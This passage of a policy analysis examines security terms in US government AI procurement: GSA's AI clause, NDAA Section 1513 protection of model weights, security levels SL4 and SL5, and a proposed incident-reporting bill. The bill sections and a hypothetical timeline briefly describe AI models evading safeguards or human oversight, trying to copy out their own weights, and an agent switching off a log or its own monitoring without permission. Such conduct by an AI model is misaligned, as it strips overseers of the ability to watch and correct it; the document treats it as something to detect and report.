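The most common complaint was that sellers would have to make promises that only a model's developer could keep. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that most contractors only integrate or use someone else's model. They cannot guarantee its neutrality, stop its developer from reviewing content or learn whether the developer has configured it to comply with foreign laws. The Coalition asked GSA not to hold a seller liable when a developer refuses to cooperate. BSA, a software industry group, also said that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to the developers.

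This problem is worst for small firms. A large cloud company may be able to negotiate special terms with OpenAI or Google, but a reseller with 12 employees has to accept the standard terms, and then either turn down the federal work or promise something it cannot deliver. PSC, which represents government contractors, wanted GSA to phase in the clause and reduce burdens that could fall disproportionately on some companies (PSC 2026).

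Sellers also worried about their intellectual property. The redraft gave the government ownership of a model's outputs even when they drew on the seller's own material. The Coalition argued that this could transfer valuable methods to the government without payment. It also objected to limits on using government feedback, because a seller that discovered a defect during federal work might be unable to use the discovery to fix its commercial product.

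Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticized the revised clause's treatment of open-source AI and its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Those principles came from President Trump's order against "woke AI" and barred sellers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the whole proposal.

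GSA conceded a good deal in the final clause, which does not cover AI that contractors use only internally. The clause also protects material that a seller develops independently after winning the contract, and it drops most of the language on ideology. Sellers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity. A spokesperson said the agency wanted to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify contractors' duties and make the clause more commercially workable.

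On other points GSA kept its terms or made them stricter. The Coalition wanted it to exempt AI features in commercial software, but the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools. Sellers must use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors, which may be harder to satisfy than the "due diligence" in the redraft. The government can suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June text allowed suspension only until the seller had fixed a performance problem.

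Civil liberties groups were relieved about the ideology terms but not fully satisfied. GSA can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject companies whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political abuse.

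GSA also adopted a test close to one Tillipman had proposed for deciding which records about government use need protection. A record now counts if it exists because the government used the model and if it reveals, alone or combined with other records, how the government works. This is sensible because a sudden rise in questions about one chemical plant could reveal an investigation, even if each question looked harmless.

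### What the clause protects

Almost all the security terms in the two drafts concern government data. The March draft mentions "model weights" only once, in a sentence that exempts developers from having to alter them. The June redraft added that a seller need not disclose its weights, source code or trade secrets. That addition is reasonable, but like the March term, it only limits what the government can demand. Neither term requires developers to protect their weights from theft.

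| Asset | Protection in the drafts | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Government data | Separation, access controls, monitoring, deletion and a ban on training | Little of importance |
| Weights of the general model | The seller keeps ownership and, in the redraft, need not disclose them | Any required defense against theft |
| Weights of a model customized for the government | The seller must treat them as confidential government information | Specific controls, such as limits on outgoing bandwidth |
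| The developer's staff | Limits on who can see government data | Background checks on people who can copy weights |
| Training systems | None, unless they hold government data or a customized model | Network isolation, physical security and tests by outside attackers |

The protection for customized models could matter more than GSA probably intended, because keeping a fine-tuned model confidential also protects much of the original model inside it. But the duty applies to the customized copy, so a thief could still take the original from another server.

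The redraft's terms on foreign control came closest to dealing with espionage. They favored developers that no foreign government could compel to reveal government data, or operational details whose disclosure would endanger the model's security. This helps against a government with legal power over the developer, but not against a foreign intelligence service that breaks into an American company.

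Nvidia's comment on the redraft shows why the clause has this gap. Bruce Andrews, the company's chief external affairs officer, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely adopted this principle in the final flow-down terms. It is a fair way to keep an agency's records private, but it works poorly for protecting weights, which may be most exposed on a research cluster that has never held government data.

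### Testing the clause on a theft of weights

Suppose an AI developer sells an assistant directly to the Agriculture Department, and the department's conversations with it stay in a separate government cloud. An intruder then copies the weights of the assistant's model from a research cluster that holds no government data.

The most important question is whether the developer has to report the theft. Both drafts use the definition of an incident from a federal information security law, which includes any event that unlawfully jeopardizes the confidentiality of information or an information system, whether or not government information is involved. The redraft, as the Coalition quotes it, requires notice of any incident "affecting any contractors" that handle government data, and this developer handles some.

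| Duty in the redraft | Does the theft trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Safeguard government data | No, because the intruder took none |
| Report the incident within 72 hours | Probably, if one reads the words literally |
| Send daily updates until the developer resolves the incident | Yes, if the reporting duty applies |
| Preserve logs and other evidence for 90 days | No, because this duty covers only incidents involving government data |
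| Report a violation of the clause | Probably not, because no term requires the developer to protect these weights |
| Keep customized models confidential | Only if the stolen copy is one that the developer customized for the department |

The developer's lawyers could reasonably dispute the second answer. The redraft's title refers to safeguarding data, and the Coalition complained that the redraft's incident terms did not distinguish AI incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. A company that wanted to keep the theft quiet could argue that GSA meant only incidents that threaten the government's records. Even a cooperative company would not know when to stop sending daily updates, since nobody can recover weights that a thief has copied.

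The answer also depends on how the department buys the assistant. If it buys from a cloud company that runs the model itself and shares no conversations with the developer, the developer handles no government data. Under the final clause, the developer would therefore not count as a subcontractor, and the flow-down terms would not apply to it. The clause would not require it to tell the government if the weights were stolen, even if thousands of officials used the model.

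If the department did learn of the theft, it could suspend use of the model, but the stolen copy would remain just as useful to the thief. The department would have trouble terminating the contract for cause unless the developer had broken some other term. Even then, the final clause limits the developer's share of the removal costs to 25 percent of the affected order, or 25 cents on an order priced at $1.

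GSA could close the reporting gap with one sentence that made unauthorized access to the weights of any supplied model a reportable incident, wherever the developer stores them. The Coalition asked GSA to define incidents specific to language models, though it wanted less reporting. A duty to report weight access costs a developer little until something goes wrong, so GSA could probably get it even in a deal that pays the developer almost nothing. Defenses at SL4 would cost the developer far more, so GSA would need to offer substantial paid business in return for requiring them.

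## Defense purchases: Section 1513 and security standards for AI contractors

The Pentagon pays AI developers much more than GSA does, so it has more to bargain with. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly defense policy law enacted on December 18, 2025, requires the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI it buys and make its contractors follow them. Unlike GSA's clause, Section 1513 lists model weights among the things to protect, which makes it the most direct American attempt so far to raise developers' security by contract. But it sets no deadline for the standards, and a year later the Pentagon does not appear to have published even a draft.

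### What Congress ordered

The idea came from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Its July 2025 defense bill, which the committee approved by 26 votes to 1, included a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. The final text, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces, requires a framework of standards and best practices and then a contract rule to enforce it. The framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security, including:

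- risks to and from the Pentagon's own workforce, such as disloyal insiders, and the training that staff need;
- supply-chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data, which an attacker has altered to corrupt a model;
- tampering by adversaries;
- accidental exposure or theft of AI systems and data;
- continuous monitoring, incident reporting and the commercial products that help with them.

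The item on insiders mentions the Pentagon's workforce but not the developer's, even though a developer's engineers can access the weights long before the Pentagon receives a model. The list is not exhaustive, so the rule writers can add the developer's staff, and they should, because a thief can bribe an employee or plant one.

Security must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of the technology "being stolen or tampered with". A very capable model would therefore need strong protection even if the Pentagon used it only for routine administrative work, which avoids the main weakness of the purchasing scheme that RAND sketched.

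The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which attackers want most. Its strictest requirements should offer protection "similar" to that of national security systems. This is the legal term for computer systems the government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons and other critical or classified work.

Congress also wanted the framework to draw on NIST's security publications and extend existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, which helps the owners of AI systems adapt standard security controls to them, is a more specific starting point. Where feasible, the extra requirements should suit all of the Pentagon's software, although they may include parts for highly capable AI. The rule writers will need that exception because some of the best protections for model weights, such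 as a physical limit on outgoing data, would make little sense for a payroll program.

To enforce the framework, the Pentagon must amend DFARS "or take other similar action". The alternative is useful because DFARS generally does not govern other transaction agreements, so a rule that appeared only in DFARS would not cover companies that sell AI under those agreements. The requirements must also fit each company's task, so a company that only stores a model would not have to follow rules meant for training one.

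The Pentagon must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the security benefits. It must seek to work with industry and academia on the framework, through a new or existing public-private partnership.

### The reach of "covered" technology

Covered technology means an AI system that the Pentagon acquires, together with "all associated components" of its development and deployment. The text lists source code, model weights, training data, details of the methods used, and the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy. The list includes nearly everything a thief would want, but each item is covered only if it is connected to a system the Pentagon acquires, so a developer's most valuable model may not be covered.

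These components need different kinds of protection. If a developer limits a server's outgoing connection to one megabit per second, a thief would need about 185 days to send two terabytes of weights through it, but less than a hundredth of a second to send a one-kilobyte description of a training method. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to a fictional scenario of AI's near future, uses files of roughly these sizes to compare the two kinds of theft.

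Protecting methods against states would require restricting researchers' travel and communication, according to RAND's report on algorithmic insights. RAND suggests that a company might reasonably choose the fourth security level for its weights and only the second for its methods. The Pentagon could require the same of its contractors. It could also exempt public web pages in the training data from theft protections, although a developer's choice of pages may itself be a secret.

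A "covered entity" is one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology under a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon. A developer whose model reaches the Pentagon only through a cloud company or reseller has no such agreement. In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects the requirements to reach deep into the supply chain anyway. The Pentagon would need a stronger flow-down clause than GSA's to achieve this, because GSA's covers only subcontractors that handle government data.

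### One developer, three cases

Imagine a developer that sells the Pentagon a model called A and is training a successor called B.

In the simplest purchase, Pentagon staff use A through a commercial interface, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Such access can serve many people. The Pentagon planned its generative AI portal, GenAI.mil, for millions of service members, employees and contractors, and on August 31, 2026, it added Grok and ChatGPT to the portal alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

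Section 1513 does not define "acquired," so the developer could argue that the Pentagon is buying answers and has not acquired a system. That argument would probably fail.

Congress also applied the rule to companies that "host" covered technology, and such companies often have not handed the model over. If A is covered, so are its weights, and the developer may have identical copies of them on many clusters, most of which serve commercial customers. The definition has no geographic limit, but Congress also asked for rules "narrowly tailored" to the technology each company handles. The Pentagon therefore has to decide whether protecting one copy is enough. The rule writers must also decide whether to carry over CMMC's exemption for off-the-shelf products, which could exclude A altogether.

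Now suppose the Pentagon installs A on a classified network. Vincent reports that it agreed to such deployments with eight companies in May 2026. The Pentagon has clearly acquired a system, and the network's defenses help protect the installed copy. But the developer still has the original. If an intruder tampers with an update on the developer's network, the developer could deliver the altered version to the classified network. The Pentagon therefore has a reason to care about the developer's security even if it does not mind who else gets the model. The rule should specify the duties of the developer, the cloud company that hosts the copy, and the Pentagon.

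B is the hardest case. It sits in the developer's data center and the Pentagon has not acquired it, so on the most natural reading, Section 1513 does not cover its weights. If the developer finishes training B on January 1, uses it for its own research and sells it to the Pentagon on June 1, the section would not require the developer to protect the weights for those five months. During that time, B might be better than any competitor's model. The section might never cover an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2.

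B could still get some protection indirectly. The source code and methods it shares with A are components of A, and securing a cluster for A also protects B if both are stored there. Developers also train some models on the answers of stronger internal ones. If the developer trained an update to A on B's answers, B was arguably involved in A's development and would therefore be a covered component, though the developer's lawyers would surely dispute this.

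| Case | What is fairly clear | What the rule writers must decide |
|---|---|---|
| A through a commercial interface | The developer deploys and hosts the model for the Pentagon | Whether paid access counts as acquiring a system, and whether commercial copies need the same protection |
| A on a classified network | The installed system is covered | Who protects the original, the installed copy and the updates |
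| B in the developer's data center | The Pentagon has not acquired it | Whether shared code, shared methods or B's role in training A brings it under the rule |

The Pentagon could narrow the gap by buying only models that the developer has protected at the required level since training ended. A developer that hoped to sell B would then have a reason to secure it early, but this would not improve security for models that the developer never plans to sell.

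### The top tier compared with SL4 and SL5

RAND's security level 4 (SL4) should stop operations by about 100 people with a year and up to $10 million to spend, and SL5 should stop operations by about 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion. Section 1513 defines its top tier by resemblance to national security systems, which range from those holding only unclassified information to those holding the most closely guarded secrets. Depending on which systems the Pentagon imitates, the tier could end up below SL4 or fairly close to SL5.

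*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a draft standard written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that brings together engineers from developers and data center operators with government specialists. The draft is a set of additions to NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, one of the publications that the Pentagon is supposed to draw on. The complete version will build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for cloud services that hold information classified as secret. A Pentagon rule that stopped at Impact Level 6 could plausibly satisfy Section 1513 and still fall short of SL5.

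The draft's additions include:

- a network with no outside connections, and within it isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single building with a physical limit on outgoing data;
- a ban on running any code in an enclave that the developer has not tested and cryptographically signed;
- buildings that meet the construction rules for intelligence facilities, with shielding against stray radio signals;
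- at least two authorized people present at all times in the most sensitive areas.

The drafters do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government's help. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centers against a determined state. If no one can, developers would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites. Commercial AI chips still lack some of the protections that the draft calls for, and manufacturers need years to add them.

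The task force is an obvious candidate for the partnership that Congress wanted. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, who know which controls would make training unworkable, contributed to the draft, though it notes that this does not imply endorsement. But the draft lets each company decide which of its models need SL5 and has its own chief security officer approve the facilities. That may be fine for a voluntary standard, but in a contract rule it would let sellers decide which models the rule covers and whether they have met it, so the Pentagon would have to make both decisions itself.

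The highest level also fits poorly with Section 1513, because it suits models like B, which the Pentagon has the least clear authority to cover. The draft is mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more inside the company than as a product. Such a developer could isolate that model completely, which is not possible for a model that answers millions of customers over the internet.

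### What high security would cost

Developers still need to improve their security substantially. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, guessed that most were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

The largest published cost estimate for SL5 comes from a 2025 essay for IFP by researchers behind RAND's scale. They estimated that full-scale, government-owned SL5 data centers would take "tens of billions in funding". This includes building whole facilities, so it is not the extra cost of securing data centers that a developer would build anyway.

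Delay is another large cost. A 2026 study of data center economics by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates that opening a hypothetical 100-megawatt American data center one year late would cost more than $500 million over its life. If the loss accumulates evenly, a $200 million contract would cover less than five months of delay at one such site. Security work need not delay construction that much, especially if the developer plans for it. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only option. Every data center that opens before the Pentagon writes its rule may therefore make compliance more expensive.

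Checking compliance costs much less. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives very uncertain estimates for outside audits that cover both safety and security.

| Item | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Basic outside audit | $300,000 to $600,000 | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Continuous audit with specialized technical checks | Several million dollars a year | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| One-year delay to a 100-megawatt data center | More than $500 million | Carnegie Endowment |
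| Full-scale SL5 data centers | Tens of billions of dollars | IFP |
| Move from SL3 to SL5 with top-priority government help | About 12 months | Dean |
| Activation of SL5 after years of preparation | Within six months, as a goal | Thiergart and colleagues |

The 12-month estimate looks optimistic. It comes from a scenario in which a Chinese theft of American model weights has shocked the US government into acting and AI is already superhuman at cybersecurity. The task force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and its six-month goal assumes that developers will have built the facilities and bought the hardware by then.

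The effect on research speed is even harder to estimate. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many people in the field strongly underestimate how much state-proof security would slow research, and that safety research might suffer more than capabilities research. For example, the draft SL5 standard bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so a researcher who wanted to examine a model's weights would have to write a program, wait for testing and approval, and repeat the process after every mistake. RAND expects protecting companies' methods at the two highest security levels to conflict even more with productivity, because people use those methods in conversations and documents all day.

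The Pentagon has to weigh this slowdown against the risk of theft. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of its closest foreign competitor, stricter security slows its research by 10 percent, and a theft would erase the whole lead. The developer would lose 1.2 months of progress a year to the slowdown. Judged only by its effect on the lead, the security is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 8 = 0.15). With a 30 percent slowdown, the reduction would have to exceed 45 points. Officials would be guessing at all of these numbers. The calculation also leaves out what a thief might do with a stolen model, such as attack power grids, which is a reason to accept more delay than the lead alone would justify.

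### Progress by December 2026

Section 1513 overlaps with other tasks in the same law. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), covers the Pentagon's own practices. It required a department-wide policy on threats such as tampering, data leaks and model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model from its answers. It also required a review of how well the Pentagon secures its AI, including software that staff use without permission. The review had to identify gaps and any new authority the Pentagon needed. Section 1533 created a team to set standards for assessing AI models, including security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

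| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Section 1513 framework and contract rule | None |
| Section 1513 status update to Congress | June 16, 2026 |
| Section 1512 policy | June 16, 2026 |
| Section 1512 report to Congress | August 31, 2026 |
| Section 1533 assessment framework | June 2027 |

All the 2026 deadlines have passed, but neither the update nor the report appears to be public. Both go to congressional committees, so the Pentagon may have delivered them privately. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets*, published after the June deadline, argued that the framework's content matters more than whether the Pentagon reports on it. That is true, but a public update would have shown contractors whether anyone was writing the framework. Section 1513 requires the framework to include a timetable, budget and measures of progress, so outsiders cannot know the schedule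 until the framework exists.

The Pentagon has issued other guidance on buying AI more quickly. On October 23, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that its head of contracting policy had sent acquisition leaders guidance on the president's directives about "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI. That official's office also manages DFARS, so it would be closely involved in any rule under Section 1513.

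Section 6601 requires the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Pentagon could turn that guidance into contract terms without devising its own defenses against spies.

### A market standard, a barrier to entry or a dead letter

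Supporters expect Section 1513 to improve security well beyond the Pentagon. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that purchasing requirements give sellers a market incentive to design secure systems. ARI lobbied for the provision, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC for AI?* (2026), also thinks it may create a de facto industry standard. The market has not already produced one because of the competitive pressure that Anthropic cites and, according to IFP's essay, because companies bear only part of the harm from a theft. A common rule would reduce both problems among developers that want to sell to the Pentagon.

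This works only if the rule covers the model copies that commercial customers use, not just a separate Pentagon version. The contract also has to be worth enough to the developer to justify the security it requires. SL3 with an outside audit might be a reasonable requirement for a $200 million contract, but SL5 would not be. For the top tier, the government would probably have to pay for part of the security or provide the facilities. Congress left room for this by requiring the framework to identify funding mechanisms.

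The opposite worry is that costly rules will protect large companies from competition. Freshfields observes that defense contractors that invested early in cybersecurity gained a competitive edge, and predicts that AI suppliers tied to noncompliant vendors will be "locked-out". A $300,000 audit could consume much of a startup's budget. Still, the burden should be lighter if the Pentagon follows Congress's instruction to match security to risk. The strictest tier would apply to the few companies that train the most capable models, and they are already large. A startup that builds a logistics tool on another company's model may never hold the weights. Requiring defenses against theft makes no sense for weights that anyone can download, although the Pentagon would still have to check those models for tampering. The company most at risk is a new frontier developer with a very capable model and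 little money, and access to a secure government facility would help it more than an exemption would.

For now, the most likely failure is that Section 1513 leads to no new requirements. Contract provisions that depend on new acquisition rules can take two to four years or longer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, which would put a rule between late 2027 and late 2029, counting from enactment. Crowell & Moring traces CMMC to the defense act for fiscal 2020, and the CMMC contract clause took effect almost six years later. At that pace, developers would not face requirements under Section 1513 until late 2031. The Pentagon also has no working audit system to extend, because CMMC's outside assessments have been suspended.

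The politics are also discouraging. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, another opinion article, published in the Washington Examiner, summarized the administration's direction as moving faster and cutting bureaucracy while keeping security requirements real. The suspended assessments would have shown whether the requirements were real. Congress also told officials to weigh security against slower development, which gives them a respectable reason to keep studying the question.

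The Pentagon can change contract rules quickly. The Department of War's class deviation on supply-chain security implemented parts of two earlier laws against contracts with Chinese military companies, and contracting officers had to apply it immediately. The Pentagon could use another class deviation to require developers to report stolen weights, limit outgoing data and submit to an outside test while it works on the harder question of SL5. Congress could also add a deadline in the defense act for fiscal 2027.

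## A proposed duty on Pentagon AI contractors to report security incidents

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want the Pentagon's largest AI contractors to report thefts of model weights within 72 hours. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which Vincent described in October, would also make these companies disclose how they protect their models and who can access the weights. The bill sets no minimum level of security, and the guidance it calls for is voluntary. The bill could therefore take effect sooner than the standards Congress ordered in Section 1513, which have no deadline.

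### Who would have to report, and what

The bill would give the Pentagon 180 days to write the rules, which would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet some further conditions. The four developers that won Pentagon contracts in 2025 are the obvious candidates, but those contracts are worth up to $200 million each. If the rules counted only the money the Pentagon had committed, a developer with a $200 million ceiling and $60 million in orders would be exempt. A developer that sells through a cloud company might also be exempt, because the cloud company would hold the deal.

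Companies would have to disclose:

- their security policies, practices and protective measures;
- who has access to the model weights and to training;
- suspected incidents that materially affect the technology's security, integrity or availability;
- unauthorized access to models or data, and any theft or sabotage;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards, acted without prompting or otherwise behaved in a worrying way.

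At least once every 90 days, each company would certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

The bill's title mentions only insider threats, but the list covers much more than disloyal employees. Its sponsors emphasize different dangers. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving toward deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks stressed theft by foreign adversaries. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* reports that Banks is particularly concerned about Chinese nationals who work for American developers. Counterintelligence officers could check a list of people with access for links to foreign spy agencies. But nationality alone is a poor guide, because a spy can also bribe or blackmail an American.

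Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill in June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which has no dollar threshold. It covers any company that provides the Pentagon with a frontier model under contract, and the secretary of defense decides which models count. This could include a small developer with a dangerous model, but if the secretary designated no models, no company would have to report.

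The June bill's definition of a reportable incident includes poisoned training data, a compromised supplier, a foreign adversary's use of an insider and a model's attempt to copy its weights out of the company. It also includes a model's increased skill at hacking or at automating AI research, if the developer had not already told the Pentagon. The definition covers theft of the weights of "an artificial intelligence model", with no stated requirement that the Pentagon have bought that model. On its face, this includes a successor still in training, which Section 1513 probably does not protect.

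### A theft of weights on the calendar

Suppose the Banks-Gillibrand rules are in force by the fall of 2027 and an intruder steals a model that the Pentagon uses.

| Date | Event | Resulting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | The developer certifies its disclosures | Next certification by November 30 |
| September 20 | The intruder copies the weights | None, because nobody has noticed |
| October 4, 9 a.m. | Security staff discover the theft | Report by 9 a.m. on October 7 |
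| October 8 | Engineers conclude that the intruder also found a serious way around the model's safeguards | Report by October 15 |
| October 14 | Engineers conclude that an AI agent had switched off a log without permission, and that this is material | Report by October 21 |
| November 30 | The developer certifies its updated disclosures | Next certification by February 28 |

The Pentagon learns of the theft 17 days after it happened, because the developer takes 14 days to detect it and the reporting limit allows three more. If the developer had to update the Pentagon only at each certification, officials might not hear about the theft for another 54 days.

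The reporting deadlines would depend on what counts as discovery. Suppose an alarm flagged unusual outgoing traffic on October 1, but staff needed three days to confirm the theft. If the alarm counts as discovery, the report is due on October 4, when the developer may not yet know what it lost. If only confirmation counts, a developer can delay the report by investigating slowly. The seven-day limit is even easier to extend, because it runs from the day the company discovers that a problem is material, and the company makes that judgment.

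The rules could require a short notice when a company first suspects a theft, and fuller reports later. Gillibrand's June bill has the same 72-hour and seven-day limits and also calls for follow-up updates, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*.

### How the deadlines compare

Defense contractors must already report cyber incidents within 72 hours under a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate frontier AI developers whether or not they sell to the government. Representative Nathaniel Moran has proposed the AI Incident Reporting Act, under which developers would notify the Commerce Department of incidents. According to PYMNTS, the department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious threats.

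| Rule | Status | Deadline | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | In force | 72 hours after discovery | A cyber incident that affects protected defense information, a system that holds it or operationally critical support |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A critical safety incident, which includes theft of weights only if it results in death or injury |
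| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | A critical safety incident, as New York defines it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | Seven days after discovery | Certain dangerous incidents, such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Proposed | 72 hours after discovery for the gravest incidents; seven days for other material problems | A national security incident, such as theft of weights; a material vulnerability or worrying model behavior |

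The 72-hour limit is therefore not new for defense contractors. The main addition is that theft of weights would itself be reportable. Under the DFARS clause, a developer may not have to report a theft from a research cluster that holds no defense information. California's law covers theft of weights only if it leads to injury, which has not yet happened when a foreign intelligence service quietly copies a model and studies it.

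The bill would also give officials a description of each company's defenses before anything went wrong, so they could judge how serious a later incident was. Neither the DFARS clause nor the state laws require a company to tell the Pentagon who can access its model weights.

State deadlines could also disappear. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) warned in *The NDAA*, a July commentary for the legal research organization LawAI, that the next defense act might be used to override state AI laws. If that happened, a federal reporting duty would matter more, although it would cover only large Pentagon contractors.

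### Reporting compared with a security standard

A security standard requires a developer to build specific defenses, such as an isolated network or a physical limit on outgoing data. Officials have to decide which defenses are good enough, and the developer may need years and a lot of money to install them. A reporting duty costs less and takes effect faster because the company mostly describes defenses it already has and incidents its staff would investigate anyway. If Congress had enacted the bill on December 20, 2026, the Pentagon would have had to issue the rules by June 18, 2027.

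But a report stops no theft. By the time the Pentagon reads it, the thief has the weights.

The disclosures might still improve security a little. A company cannot truthfully certify who has access to its weights unless it keeps an accurate list, and one that finds 900 people on it may decide to cut access to 100. The reports could also help officials write the Section 1513 standards. If three developers lost data through their cloud suppliers, for example, the Pentagon would know to concentrate on suppliers.

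The House has considered a weaker measure that would give contractors guidance without requiring them to report incidents. Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered it in June as an amendment to the House defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon issue guidance within 180 days on vetting staff, controlling access and detecting unusual activity, but contractors would not have to adopt any of the recommendations. The amendment has no dollar threshold, so the guidance would also reach small contractors, which might find it the most useful. The Pentagon would not have to report to Congress on the results until July 2028, and without incident reports it would have trouble telling whether the guidance had worked.

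### What the Pentagon could do with the reports

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model privately and test thousands of ways to deceive it. If the Pentagon uses the same model, it has to assume the thief can rehearse attacks on its systems. If the contractor reported the theft quickly, officials could restrict the model's use, check recent updates for tampering and warn other contractors about the intruder's methods. They could also ask the FBI or the NSA to help find the intruder.

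A report of worrying model behavior could be just as useful. If a model had switched off its own monitoring while the developer was using it internally, the Pentagon could revoke the model's permission to change security settings before the same thing happened on a military network.

Each of these steps requires someone who can read the report quickly and has the authority to act. If eight companies qualified, they would file at least 32 certifications a year, which should be manageable. The readers would need to understand both espionage and AI, because a counterintelligence officer may not know whether a model's behavior is alarming, and an AI specialist may not recognize a foreign recruiter's approach to an engineer.

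A small permanent team would be a better recipient for the reports than the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, a group of senior officials that Congress created in the 2026 defense act to prepare for advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget, and it will cease to exist at the end of 2027. They also quote a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins". A department with that attitude may be slow to suspend a popular model after a bad report.

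The reports would also be valuable to a thief. Together they would describe the leading developers' defenses, their unrepaired weaknesses and who has access to their model weights. A spy could use the access lists to choose whom to bribe. The government has lost sensitive records before. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check data on 21.5 million people.

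Officials could reduce the damage from a leak by collecting less. A company could report how many people have access, what jobs they do and how it vetted them, and keep the names on its own premises for inspectors to see. But counterintelligence officers could not then routinely check the names against their files. The Pentagon could also store each company's reports separately on a classified network, though analysts would then find it harder to notice the same intruder at several developers.

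### The incentive not to look

A developer can't report a theft it doesn't detect. Suppose ten intruders get into each of two developers' networks in a year. One developer has good monitoring and detects eight of them, while the other detects two. If officials only count reports, the second developer looks four times as safe. Good monitoring would then hurt a developer in the next competition for a contract.

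Missing logs can also be an honest mistake, as in Anthropic's eleven-month lapse with its biological weapons filters. The Pentagon therefore needs to know how thoroughly a company looks for incidents, as well as what it finds. The disclosures about security practices would help if the rules required companies to report which systems they log, how long they keep the logs and when outsiders last tested whether their staff could spot an intruder.

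The False Claims Act could also discourage deliberate ignorance, because a developer that switched off its alarms and then certified that its disclosures were complete would be taking a serious legal risk. For the act to work well, the rules should make certification a condition of payment, so that the company could not easily argue that a false statement was immaterial.

Punishing every reported theft would give companies more reason to hide thefts. The Pentagon could promise not to end a contract merely because a company reported an intrusion on time, and penalize only concealment and failure to fix known weaknesses. Some companies would then keep their contracts despite poor security, which is one reason to also set a minimum security standard.

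### The defense act for fiscal 2027

The standalone bill will expire on January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, so the annual defense act is its most realistic route into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the act already included a closely related measure. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), Bill Sponsor's copy of that version, lists the measure as Section 1634, "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". Banks has also described the reporting duty as part of his work on the defense act.

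The House passed its own version on July 22, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. Section 1634 was in the June draft, but the negotiators may have dropped it. Even if they kept it, both chambers must pass the act and the president must sign it before the duty becomes law.

None of the section titles in the Senate draft mentions last year's framework for AI security or a deadline for it. The draft has a new Section 1513, but it concerns parts for nuclear missiles. Several other sections deal with AI security:

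| Section of the Senate draft | Subject | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
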